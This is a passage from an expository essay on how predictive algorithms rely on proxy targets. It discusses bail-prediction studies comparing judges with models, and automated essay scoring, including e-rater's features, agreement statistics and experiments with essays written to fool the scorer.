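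Companies can partly correct for the flaws in a stand-in such as clicks. People click on the first search results partly because they come first, and once eye-tracking studies had measured this effect, engineers could allow for it in ranking. A company can also survey a small sample of users, learn how their behaviour relates to what they say they want, and apply that relationship to everyone else. Or it can compare quick behaviours with slower ones. If a kind of article gets many clicks but few people read it to the end, the clicks are probably a poor guide.

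Adding more objectives doesn't replace this work. A route planner can balance travel time against fuel because it has data on both, but a news feed can't include what readers would choose on reflection until someone finds a way to measure it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's earlier advice to managers, to state all their goals, is therefore not enough here.

### Design error or recurring fault?

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, attribute failures like these to poor construction. They study criminal justice, where builders often predict a single outcome although the decision depends on several, which is the omitted payoff bias mentioned earlier. Builders also use records that past decisions have filtered. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if a judge released that person, just as the fund learns first-year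 grades only for students who enrolled. Economists have methods for such problems, but vendors have little reason to use them. The agencies that buy algorithms can rarely judge their quality, and no regulator requires trials like those for new medicines.

Ludwig and Mullainathan regard racial bias as largely another omitted payoff, because society cares about fairness as well as accuracy and the builder pursued only accuracy. Once fairness is a stated aim, the builder can have the model predict convictions instead of arrests, or focus on serious offences, where police have less discretion. The model can even use race to correct for bias in the arrest records. Suppose half of a city's arrests of minority residents are false and none of its arrests of White residents are. A model given each person's race can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence of an offence when the person is a minority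 resident, while a model without that input has to treat every arrest alike.

Their proof of concept is a tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan helped build for pretrial release decisions in New York City. The tool it replaced in 2019 recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants. The new tool recommended release for 83.9% and 83.5%. Judges made the final decisions, and despite the nearly equal recommendations, they released White defendants at a rate three percentage points higher.

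The city also set new thresholds that allowed far more releases, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better design. Ludwig and Mullainathan's success also comes from a decision in which the target was already unusually close to the goal. New York law directs judges to consider mainly whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, and courts record exactly that. They acknowledge that sentencing is a worse fit for prediction, because judges also weigh remorse and personal culpability.

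In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues think that repair will usually fall short. They examined eight consequential systems for seven shortcomings, including a mismatch between the target and what the developers care about, and found at least partial evidence of all seven in every system. For example, a child-welfare tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, because nobody can record all maltreatment. A college's tool for predicting dropout may count a student who takes a term off for a family emergency as a dropout. Developers can rarely observe the goal directly, so some mismatch will nearly always remain. Social scientists also accept proxies, but they mostly study groups, while these scores are used to make decisions about individuals.

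Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to justify a system before using it on people. At present, critics have to prove that it does harm. As a modest minimum, systems should live up to their developers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues also take the stakes into account, so a travel agency predicting who will book a holiday has much less to justify than a court.

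Wang and colleagues recommend setting priorities by category as one alternative, as the United States did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. The age groups reflected predicted risk, but health workers came early partly in recognition of the dangers they had accepted. A model that ranked people by their risk of death would have left out that reason. Categories also leave things out, and organised groups can shape them to their own advantage, as the preference for veterans in housing assistance suggests. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that the public can at least understand and debate such rules.

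The disagreement is partly about what algorithms should be compared with. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare them with people, whose biases are hard to find and harder to change. They note that experiments exposing discrimination in hiring have been widely publicized for two decades, with little effect. Wang and colleagues compare algorithms with what their developers promised. An algorithm can fall short of those promises and still improve on the judge or recruiter it assists.

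Even if there is always a gap between the stand-in and the intended quality, it may not always matter. In the two-trait example, a machine that ignores half of the intended quality still reaches a correlation of 0.89 when r is 0.6. Wang and colleagues record whether there is evidence of each shortcoming, but say little about how much harm it does. For five of the eight systems, the evidence of a mismatch is partial, meaning it concerns a similar system or consists of their own analysis. The fault's recurrence is a good reason to make developers look for it, but a weaker reason to presume that every such system fails.

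The health case partly supports both sides. Once the researchers had found the fault, they could remove most of it by changing the label, as Ludwig and Mullainathan would expect. But the algorithm was already in use across the country, and it took outsiders with rare access to its workings to find the fault. Requiring the manufacturer to show that cost was a fair measure of need might have exposed it sooner.

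The repair was also possible only because hospitals record illness as well as spending. The scholarship fund has no record of promise that it could use instead. It could define a better label, such as what its students have achieved ten years after the award, but it would have to wait a decade for its first data.

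## When human scorers depart from the stated criterion, are they weighing something real?

The scholarship fund has no record of applicants' promise, but a member of its old committee might still recognise it. Suppose the fund shows her the model's predicted grades and lets her change the ranking, and she moves one applicant above another with a higher predicted grade. Her decision has three possible explanations.

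A scorer who changes the model's ranking may be pursuing a goal that the target omits. For example, she may think hardship deserves compensation regardless of the applicant's later grades. She may also have information that the model never receives, such as a teacher's letter explaining that the applicant's marks fell during an illness that is now over, and so expect better grades than the model predicts. Or the change may be noise. She may have just read several dull applications, and on another day she would have left the order alone.

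If the fund shares her goals and she interprets her information correctly, the explanations have different effects:

| What moved the scorer | Effect on the target | Effect on the intended quality |
|---|---|---|
| A missing goal | Usually worse | Better |
| Private information | Better | Better |
| Noise | Worse | Worse |

Someone who checks scorers' departures only against first-year grades can therefore detect useful private information, but cannot tell whether a scorer was weighing a goal the criterion leaves out or just adding noise. Much of the best evidence comes from bail decisions, where this problem is smaller because the law allows judges few goals.

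### The broken leg

The classic argument for private information comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, even if it is the best available for professors in general. Nobody could add an input for every such event, because each is rare and there are too many kinds.

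Meehl nevertheless favoured formulas. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical predictions did at least as well in nearly all of them. A meta-analysis of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues (2000) found statistical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. Statistical predictions were clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies, and clinicians' were clearly better in 16% at most. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later suggested that people free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Unlike a broken leg, most details that catch a clinician's attention are neither obvious nor decisive.

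Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) say in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that this older research left two problems open. Researchers often knew the outcomes only for people already selected, such as applicants who got the job. They also tended to compare humans and formulas on a single outcome, although an employer may want several things from a new recruit. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to deal with both problems in a study of bail in New York City.

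### New York's judges against a prediction

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They tested it on 110,938 cases left out of the training data.

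The judges released 73.6% of defendants, including 48.5% of the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest. Of the people released from this riskiest group, 56.3% missed court. Releasing them looks like a mistake, but the judges may have thought that jail was justified only at an even higher risk. They may also have known something about the defendants they did jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues had no outcomes for jailed defendants, a gap they call the selective labels problem. It arises whenever past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. To address it, they used the fact that a defendant's judge depended largely on who was on duty. Lenient and strict judges who worked in the same courthouse, on the same day of the week and in the same month, therefore saw similar defendants on average. The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The release rate was 82.9% in the most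 lenient group and 6.6 percentage points lower in the next.

They then took the defendants whom the most lenient group of judges had released. On paper, they jailed more of these defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, until the release rate fell to that of the next group. This required no guesses, because the outcomes of everyone released were on record. The stricter judges had reduced failures to appear by 9.9% compared with the most lenient group. Following the model's predictions would have reduced them by 20.1% with the same number of people in jail. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by raising the jailing rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6.

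The stricter judges could have drawn all their additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. If the judges had private information about which apparently safe defendants were about to flee, jailing those people should have prevented more failures than following the model, but it prevented fewer.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the simulation had benefited from lenient judges being unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants. They trained a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released. If those judges had screened people better, the model should have predicted too few failures among the stricter judges' releases, but its predictions were about right.

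A more ambitious simulation re-ranked all defendants by predicted risk. At the judges' overall release rate, failures to appear fell by 24.7%. With failures to appear held constant, the number of people in jail fell by 41.9%. The version Kleinberg and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018 has the same two figures.

This simulation releases some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's behaviour from similar defendants who went free. Those estimates could be wrong if the judges saw something that never enters the file, such as a gang tattoo. But most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes were known. Even when Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that defendants released beyond the most lenient judges' rates were three times as likely to miss court as the model predicted,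 failures to appear fell by 18.4%.

### Omitted payoff bias

The comparison might still be unfair if the judges cared about something besides missed court dates. Suppose that a judge weighs the costs of releasing someone like this:

cost of release = a × chance of missing court + b × chance of a violent crime + other costs

A ranking based on the first term alone could reduce missed court dates but increase violent crime. It would lead to fewer missed court dates than the decisions of a judge who sensibly accepted more of them to keep violent people in jail. Concluding from this that the ranking was better overall would be omitted payoff bias.

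Kleinberg and colleagues did not know the judges' weights, so they measured other outcomes separately. They ranked defendants by each kind of risk in turn and always released as many as the judges had. These are the changes compared with the judges' decisions:

| Outcome used for the ranking | Failures to appear | Rearrests | Murder, rape and robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | −24.7% | −11.1% | −13.3% |
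| Murder, rape and robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −57.3% |

Since all the figures are reductions, a judge who cared only about these outcomes would prefer either ranking to the actual decisions, however the judge weighted them. Ranking by flight risk also reduced the gravest crimes because people likely to miss court also tend to be likely to commit those crimes, as with the positively correlated traits in the two-trait example. But a court that cared mainly about murder, rape and robbery would give up most of the possible reduction in those crimes by choosing failure to appear as its target, even though it would still do better than its judges.

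Judges might also have accepted more failures to appear to avoid racial disparities. Under the ordinary ranking, Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of the people in jail, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers required the jail population to have the same proportions of Black and Hispanic defendants as under the judges, failures to appear still fell by 24.6%. When they required equal release rates for all groups, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 82.0% and failures fell by 23.0%. Concern about these disparities therefore cannot explain much of why the judges did worse.

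Other goals are harder to test because the records don't contain the relevant facts. A judge might be reluctant to jail someone with a job or small children, but the New York data included neither employment nor family status. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 experiment with 16 Philadelphia judges, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive bail guidelines based on predictions. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. If the judges had already been balancing all their goals well, they should have had little reason to follow guidelines that ignored some of them.

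The experiment with Philadelphia's judges is weak evidence that they had previously been wrong. A judge can follow a recommendation without changing any belief, for example because they expect less blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. Some of Philadelphia's judges may have complied for the same reason, without changing their view of the defendants.

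### The predicted judge

To find out what the judges' unrecorded reasons were worth, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model with the judges' decisions as its label. It learned how likely a judge was to release someone with a given age, charge and criminal record, and it never received data on who later missed court. They call this model the predicted judge. It keeps the judges' usual response to the recorded facts and drops everything else:

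judge's ranking = response to recorded facts + effect of everything unrecorded

predicted judge's ranking = response to recorded facts

The unrecorded part contains private information, such as what a defendant says in court, and irrelevant influences, such as the judge's mood. The real judges should outperform the model if the private information improves their decisions more than the irrelevant influences worsen them, and should do worse than the model if the reverse is true.

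The model of the judges did better than the judges themselves. The second most lenient group of judges reduced failures to appear by 9.9% by jailing an additional 6.6 percentage points of defendants. If they had jailed the same number of people in the order the predicted judge ranked them, the reduction would have been 13.4%. The model trained on defendants' behaviour would have reached 20.1%, so the predicted judge achieved about a third of that model's improvement over the real judges. In a 1971 study of graduate admissions, Dawes called replacing people with a model of themselves "judgmental bootstrapping".

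Models trained on the decisions of one judge at a time also did better than the actual judges. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from combining many judges' opinions, though a crowd often does better than its members. Models that predicted judges' decisions also did better than real judges in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 urban counties.

The result is a net effect, so judges may still have some private information. They may recognise some real broken legs and imagine many more. The result also does not show that the judges handled the recorded facts well. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI-assisted judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that the published New York study traced many errors to the current charge. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants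 as dangerous when it was serious. A model of the judges would reproduce this pattern, which may be why it achieved only part of the improvement.

The test also can't distinguish noise from an unrecorded goal. If a judge releases a father because his children have no one else to look after them, and he then misses court, the decision counts as a mistake. The predicted judge has no information about the children and might have jailed him. Many such decisions would make real judges look erratic even if they consistently pursued a worthwhile goal. New York law makes this interpretation less convincing, because it allowed judges to consider family and employment only as evidence about flight risk. Still, some judges may have considered them for other reasons.

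Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because judges have fewer other goals in bail decisions than in sentencing. Essay markers and the scholarship committee also have broader goals than a bail judge. If the committee chooses students for promise, some of its best decisions will look like noise in a test based on first-year grades.

### Choices that no permitted goal could justify

A judge who departs from the stated criterion can always claim to have had other reasons. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies a test, developed by Rambachan, for when that claim fails. The test allows judges to have any private information, and the researcher doesn't need to know how harsh the judges want to be.

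Suppose a judge jails everyone with more than a 30% chance of missing court. If she estimates that chance correctly, by whatever method, the people she releases have an average risk of at most 30%, and those she jails have an average risk of at least 30%. This holds in any group of defendants, whether their records look good or bad. So the people she releases from a group with bad records cannot miss court more often than the people she jails from a group with good records would have. If they do, no private information can make her choices consistent with any single threshold.

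The failure rate of jailed defendants is unknown, but the more lenient judges' decisions put an upper limit on it. A judge fails the test if even this limit is too low to justify the jailings. Rambachan and Ludwig also let the threshold vary with characteristics that a judge might care about for their own sake, using race and age in one version and race and whether the charge was a felony in another. Including race keeps researchers from mistaking a judge's prejudice for a wrong prediction, but it does not make race a legitimate reason.

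Among the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 20% failed the test after a correction for testing so many judges, and 32% failed when thresholds could vary by race and felony charge. The clearest failures all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and the judges responded too little to the difference between them. Every judge passed for defendants in the middle of the risk range.

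The 20% is a minimum, since a judge can make many mistakes and still pass the test. But the result depends on limiting which characteristics may change the threshold. If the threshold could depend on everything about a defendant, recorded or not, some set of goals would justify any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances could be a problem. If defendants with young children missed court more often, and judges were also more reluctant to jail them, the test could count compassion as a prediction error. They found that no goal of the kinds they allowed could justify the choices.

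### When judges overrule a score

The New York judges did not see the model's predictions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges did receive risk scores, along with a recommendation to release or detain. Their data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

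Some judges may overrule the algorithm only because they want to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They also could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a given level, so the researchers used the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below that level went free.

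They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, meaning that more of the people they released missed court or were arrested again. The other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion increased such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

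Differences in goals do not easily explain this. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent rearrests and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, in that they released White and non-White defendants with the same risk of misconduct at more similar rates.

Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Managers who often overruled hiring recommendations made worse hires, and many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know more.

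Some algorithms are also worse than the people who use them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received a risk score in some cases, depending on whether a digit of the case number was even. The score was a weighted index of age and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision Making*, found that it had little overall effect on the judges' decisions in 1,891 cases. A later analysis of the trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that the judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time and that their error rates with and without the score did not differ significantly. The recommendations alone led to more errors than the judges made unaided, because too many of them were for cash bail.

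The mid-Atlantic city also used a simple points system, so simplicity doesn't explain why most judges there did worse than their algorithm. Part of the explanation may be that Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which removes the effect of an algorithm being too harsh. The Wisconsin analysis includes that effect, and judges can improve on an overly harsh algorithm by being more lenient, even if they are no better at telling defendants apart.

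Sentencing in Virginia shows that overrides are hard to interpret when judges have goals beyond predicting reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which judges departed from an algorithm's advice according to the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with lighter sentences. A judge may legitimately regard a young offender as less culpable, which an algorithm that predicts reoffending doesn't take into account. But judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the algorithm advised, which may reflect bias. The power to overrule the algorithm lets judges act on bias as well as on legitimate considerations.

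### The judges whose overrides helped

The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city were hard to tell apart from the others. They did not overrule the algorithm significantly more or less often, and Angelova and colleagues found no significant relation between performance and experience, gender, race, political party, a law degree or work as a prosecutor. But former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Performance was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's results in the first and second halves of the period, after allowing for statistical noise.

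The two groups also used the facts the algorithm had in much the same way, but differed in how they handled everything else. Angelova and colleagues built models of the judges' decisions, like the predicted judge in New York. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their private information was worth more than the noise they added. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions.

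Most of this information was on paper. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a report. The report contained details the algorithm did not use, such as a threat against a witness or an address in another state. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors such as a threat, which predicted it well.

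They also overreacted to dramatic events. After a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, although the event contained no information about those defendants. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, and the weaker judges relied more on money bail.

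These differences are only suggestive, because the sample has 62 judges and the estimates for individual judges are noisy. The researchers classed a judge as low-skill if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group may therefore include judges who probably did somewhat worse than the algorithm.

Still, the pattern fits Meehl's example. A useful exception depends on a fact that the formula lacks and that is strongly related to the outcome, as a broken leg is to a trip to the cinema. The weaker judges often responded to facts that were merely noticeable. Practice alone may not teach people the difference, because a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released and so can't discover that a decision to detain was mistaken. In laboratory studies of lay people predicting reoffending, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi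 report that participants who learned immediately whether each prediction was right did much better than those in studies without feedback.

To give its committee member feedback, the scholarship fund could ask her to write down a reason each time she changes the ranking, and later compare the model's predictions with the grades of the students she moved up. If students whose marks had fallen during an illness regularly did better than predicted, her reading of the teachers' letters would have proved useful. The comparison would not test her judgement of promise, because a student might have a poor first year and still justify her choice ten years later.

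## Does training on human marks teach a machine what the markers valued?

If a member of the old scholarship committee could recognise promise, her past marks partly reflect that ability. The fund could train a model on those marks instead of on first-year grades, without anyone having to define promise. Researchers began trying this remedy on school essays in the 1960s, and essay marking has since produced sixty years of evidence about it.

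### Qualities and counts

In December 1964, Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade, an attempt to mark essays by computer. His 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguished "trins" from "proxes". A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of words missing from a list of common ones.

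At least four teachers independently marked each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes, including the number of commas, the number of prepositions and average word length. Regression then gave the weights that best predicted the teachers' marks. The predictions correlated with the marks at 0.71. Individually, average word length correlated with the marks at 0.51, the number of commas at 0.34 and spelling errors at −0.21.

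For a stricter test, Page fitted the weights to half of a set of 276 essays and used them to mark the other half. He printed the correlations between the computer and four human judges under the title "Which one is the computer?" They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer can't be identified from their pattern.

Critics had told Page that a computer might manage spelling and punctuation but would fail at originality. He therefore had English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 proxes predicted the ratings for creativity slightly better (0.71) than those for mechanics (0.69). The teachers agreed less about creativity, and when Page corrected for this, the figures were 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. He concluded that the difficulty with creativity lay in the human ratings and not in the machine.

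Counts of commas and letters could also have produced this result without measuring creativity. Pupils with original ideas may tend to use longer words, or fluent prose may have made the teachers more generous about everything else. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words within every sentence would have left nearly all the counts the same and changed the mark very little.

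### How e-rater produces a mark

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, has used a program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two concern organisation and development, and two measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question at each mark from 1 to 6.

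The program standardises each feature, which means expressing it as a distance from the average essay in standard deviations (z). It multiplies each result by a weight (w) and adds them up:

mark = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

ETS chooses a and b so that the machine's marks have the same average and spread as a human marker's.

To measure organisation, the software labels passages as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. It then compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan that has three main points, each with support. A missing part lowers the organisation score, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. The software measures development as the average length of the labelled passages. It therefore credits a supporting idea for its presence and length, whether or not the idea is true or supports anything.

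Organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two features that depend on the question's vocabulary had 15% of the weight on average. Even when the task was to criticise an argument on the GMAT, a test for business schools, the other eight features had more than 70% of the weight.

Attali and Burstein also tried a single fixed set of weights for school essays, GMAT essays and English-language tests. The resulting scores agreed with human marks about as well as scores from weights fitted to each question. Good writers tend to do well on many features at once, so quite different weightings predict the marks equally well, and nobody can tell from the marks which weighting the markers had in mind. In older systems with dozens of features, the same feature could raise the mark in one model and lower it in another.

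### What agreement statistics measure

Developers judge such systems mainly by how closely their marks match human ones. The simplest measure is the share of essays with identical marks, but it treats a miss by one point like a miss by four. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and allows for chance:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired marks) / (average squared difference if every mark from one judge were paired with every mark from the other)

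A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that a human gives five essays the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that three machines mark the same essays on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Machine | Its marks | Identical marks | Correlation with the human | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
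| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Machine A misses two essays by one point each, so its average squared difference is 2/5 = 0.4. The average squared difference across all pairings of a human mark with a machine mark is 2.8, so its QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.8 = 0.86. Machine B misses the same two essays by two points each and has a much lower QWK. Machine C puts the essays in the right order but marks each one a point too high, which lowers its QWK but not its correlation with the human marks.

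Machines do well on this measure. Shermis (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses*, describes a public trial in 2012 that used essays from the high-stakes tests of six American states. Across eight sets of essays, pairs of human markers had QWKs from 0.61 to 0.85, and the machines' QWKs ranged from 0.60 to 0.84.

But all of these statistics are calculated from two columns of numbers, which contain no information about why either judge chose a mark. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that considered only an essay's length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another. They call such a system clearly invalid, and so regard agreement on single essays as insufficient evidence for any system, including their own.

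A later contest gives some evidence that the learned patterns may be specific to particular questions. Shermis reports that competitors scored answers to reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American survey of school achievement. On 20 questions with marked answers to train on, the three winners reached QWKs of 0.87 to 0.89, while human markers reached 0.91. On two further questions without marked answers, the best entry reached 0.53. Agreement should have fallen less if the system had learned what markers generally value in an answer, although human markers also usually practise on sample answers before they start.

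### Construct underrepresentation

In educational measurement, a test's construct is the quality it is meant to measure. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of that quality. An English exam without a speaking section underrepresents the ability to use English, however accurately it measures reading and writing.

Barkaoui and Woodworth write that automated essay scoring systems cannot measure whether the content is meaningful, how good the argument is or how well the essay would persuade a reader, and they describe this as a main criticism of automated scoring. They also cite a finding that content explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores from Criterion, a classroom service built on e-rater.

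As in the two-trait example, a machine that measures only fluency can agree closely with markers who weigh fluency and argument equally, as long as the two traits are strongly correlated among the students. Training on the marks does not repair the omission, because the model has no measure of argument. Training only adjusts the weight the model gives to fluency as a substitute.

The substitute may work quite well as long as students write normally. Attali and Burstein studied almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays on different questions. The e-rater marks for the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the averaged marks of two human markers correlated at 0.58. After allowing for noise in both kinds of mark, Attali and Burstein estimated that human and machine scores ranked students almost identically. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers,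 Burstein and colleagues, 2000) compared both kinds of mark with indicators of writing ability from outside the test. Human and machine marks had broadly similar, modest correlations with these indicators.

The near-perfect estimate, though, describes a population of students, not what the program responds to in an essay. It depends on fluent students also tending to argue well. Critics have long objected that automated scoring works only with essays written in good faith, and two groups of researchers tested this by writing essays in bad faith.

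### Essays written to fool the machine

ETS ran the first of these tests on its own product. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), volunteers tried to write essays that e-rater would mark too high or too low. According to a bibliography published by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater came within one point of the human readers on only 65%. An essay that repeated the same paragraphs could earn the top mark of 6. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not mark essays accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

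In a chapter on the same study, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that later versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to a human. That dealt with the trick but left the ten features unchanged.

The second test came from a critic, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built the BABEL generator with three undergraduates in 2014, meeting once a week for four weeks. Given one to three keywords, it produces long, grammatical-looking nonsense, such as "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity". Perelman says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the design relied largely on the features ETS had published for e-rater. Four scoring engines gave BABEL's output high marks.

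Perelman paid to submit the essays to an ETS website where people practise for the GRE. Of the 38 that received marks, 16 got a 6, and no pair of essays scored below 4 and 4. All but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. He had made them longer by generating two texts from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. Perelman records in *BABEL Generator*, a web page about the experiment, that the site gave another essay a zero as off topic or unreadable and warned that it was too long.

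ETS again responded with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, present it as part of a process in which developers learn of new strategies and build defences against them. Perelman objects that it solves a nonexistent problem, since no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. Candidates can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the detector to miss these tactics. He also notes that the newer e-rater still gave moderate to high marks to the essays the detector flagged. On a task that asked for a comparison of two sources, nearly all of them got a 5.

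The experiment shows that an essay can get a high mark from e-rater without meaning anything. Perelman takes this as proof that automated scoring doesn't work, but that conclusion is broader than the result supports. The experiment gives little evidence of how often real candidates benefit from writing nonsense, and nonsense would not score well where a human also reads the essay. If flagged essays go to a person, e-rater's mark for them matters less too.

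Evidence from real candidates is more troubling, though harder to interpret. Perelman cites ETS research from 2012 in which e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human markers did. The ETS researchers suggested that some candidates had memorised long passages in coaching schools. A human might mark such a passage down for being slightly off topic, while e-rater would give it credit for grammar and structure. Perelman adds that e-rater misses about half of all errors with articles. The program also gave African American candidates lower marks than human readers did. As when medical costs are used to measure medical need, a substitute that worked well on average tracked the intended quality differently in different groups. Human readers have biases too, so the gaps alone don't show which mark was right in either case.

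### What markers do with a rubric

A model trained on marks can at best learn what markers do, which is not always what their rubric requires. In *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, Kim and Jo (2024) review research showing that markers combine the written criteria with their own standards. A 2002 study by Lumley found that markers often struggle to internalize the written criteria. Scoring several traits separately is also mentally demanding, which leaves room for bias and inconsistency. These findings fit Sadler's report of markers who settle on a grade and then adjust the points.

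Markers can also change how they use the criteria over time. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) call this rater drift in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*. ETS tries to control it with calibration, in which markers check their scoring against agreed standards before they continue.

Even trained markers often disagree. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, analysed 27,683 essays from the TCF, an official French test used for purposes such as naturalisation and immigration to Canada. Two markers had independently placed each essay on the six-level European scale, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). They chose the same level for 51% of the essays, adjacent levels for 46%, and levels two apart for the remaining 3%.

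Training removes some of this inconsistency, as it did with the model of New York's judges. But it preserves any habit that most markers share. If they usually reward length more than the rubric allows, the model learns to do the same, and this improves its score on measures of agreement.

### The highest agreement that noisy marks allow

Because the marks contain noise, even a perfect scorer would not match them exactly. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates how close it could get. He treats each mark as a true score plus independent error:

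mark = true score + error

The true score is the average mark that the whole population of markers would give. The reliability of a set of marks is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. Suppose that half of the variance in a single marker's marks is error, so that the reliability ρ₁ is 0.5. Averaging two markers halves the error variance and raises the reliability ρ₂ to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Uto derives two ceilings for agreement with the two-marker average:

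a perfect predictor of true scores: QWK ≈ √ρ₂ = 0.82

a machine with as much error as one human: QWK ≈ √(ρ₁ × ρ₂) = 0.58

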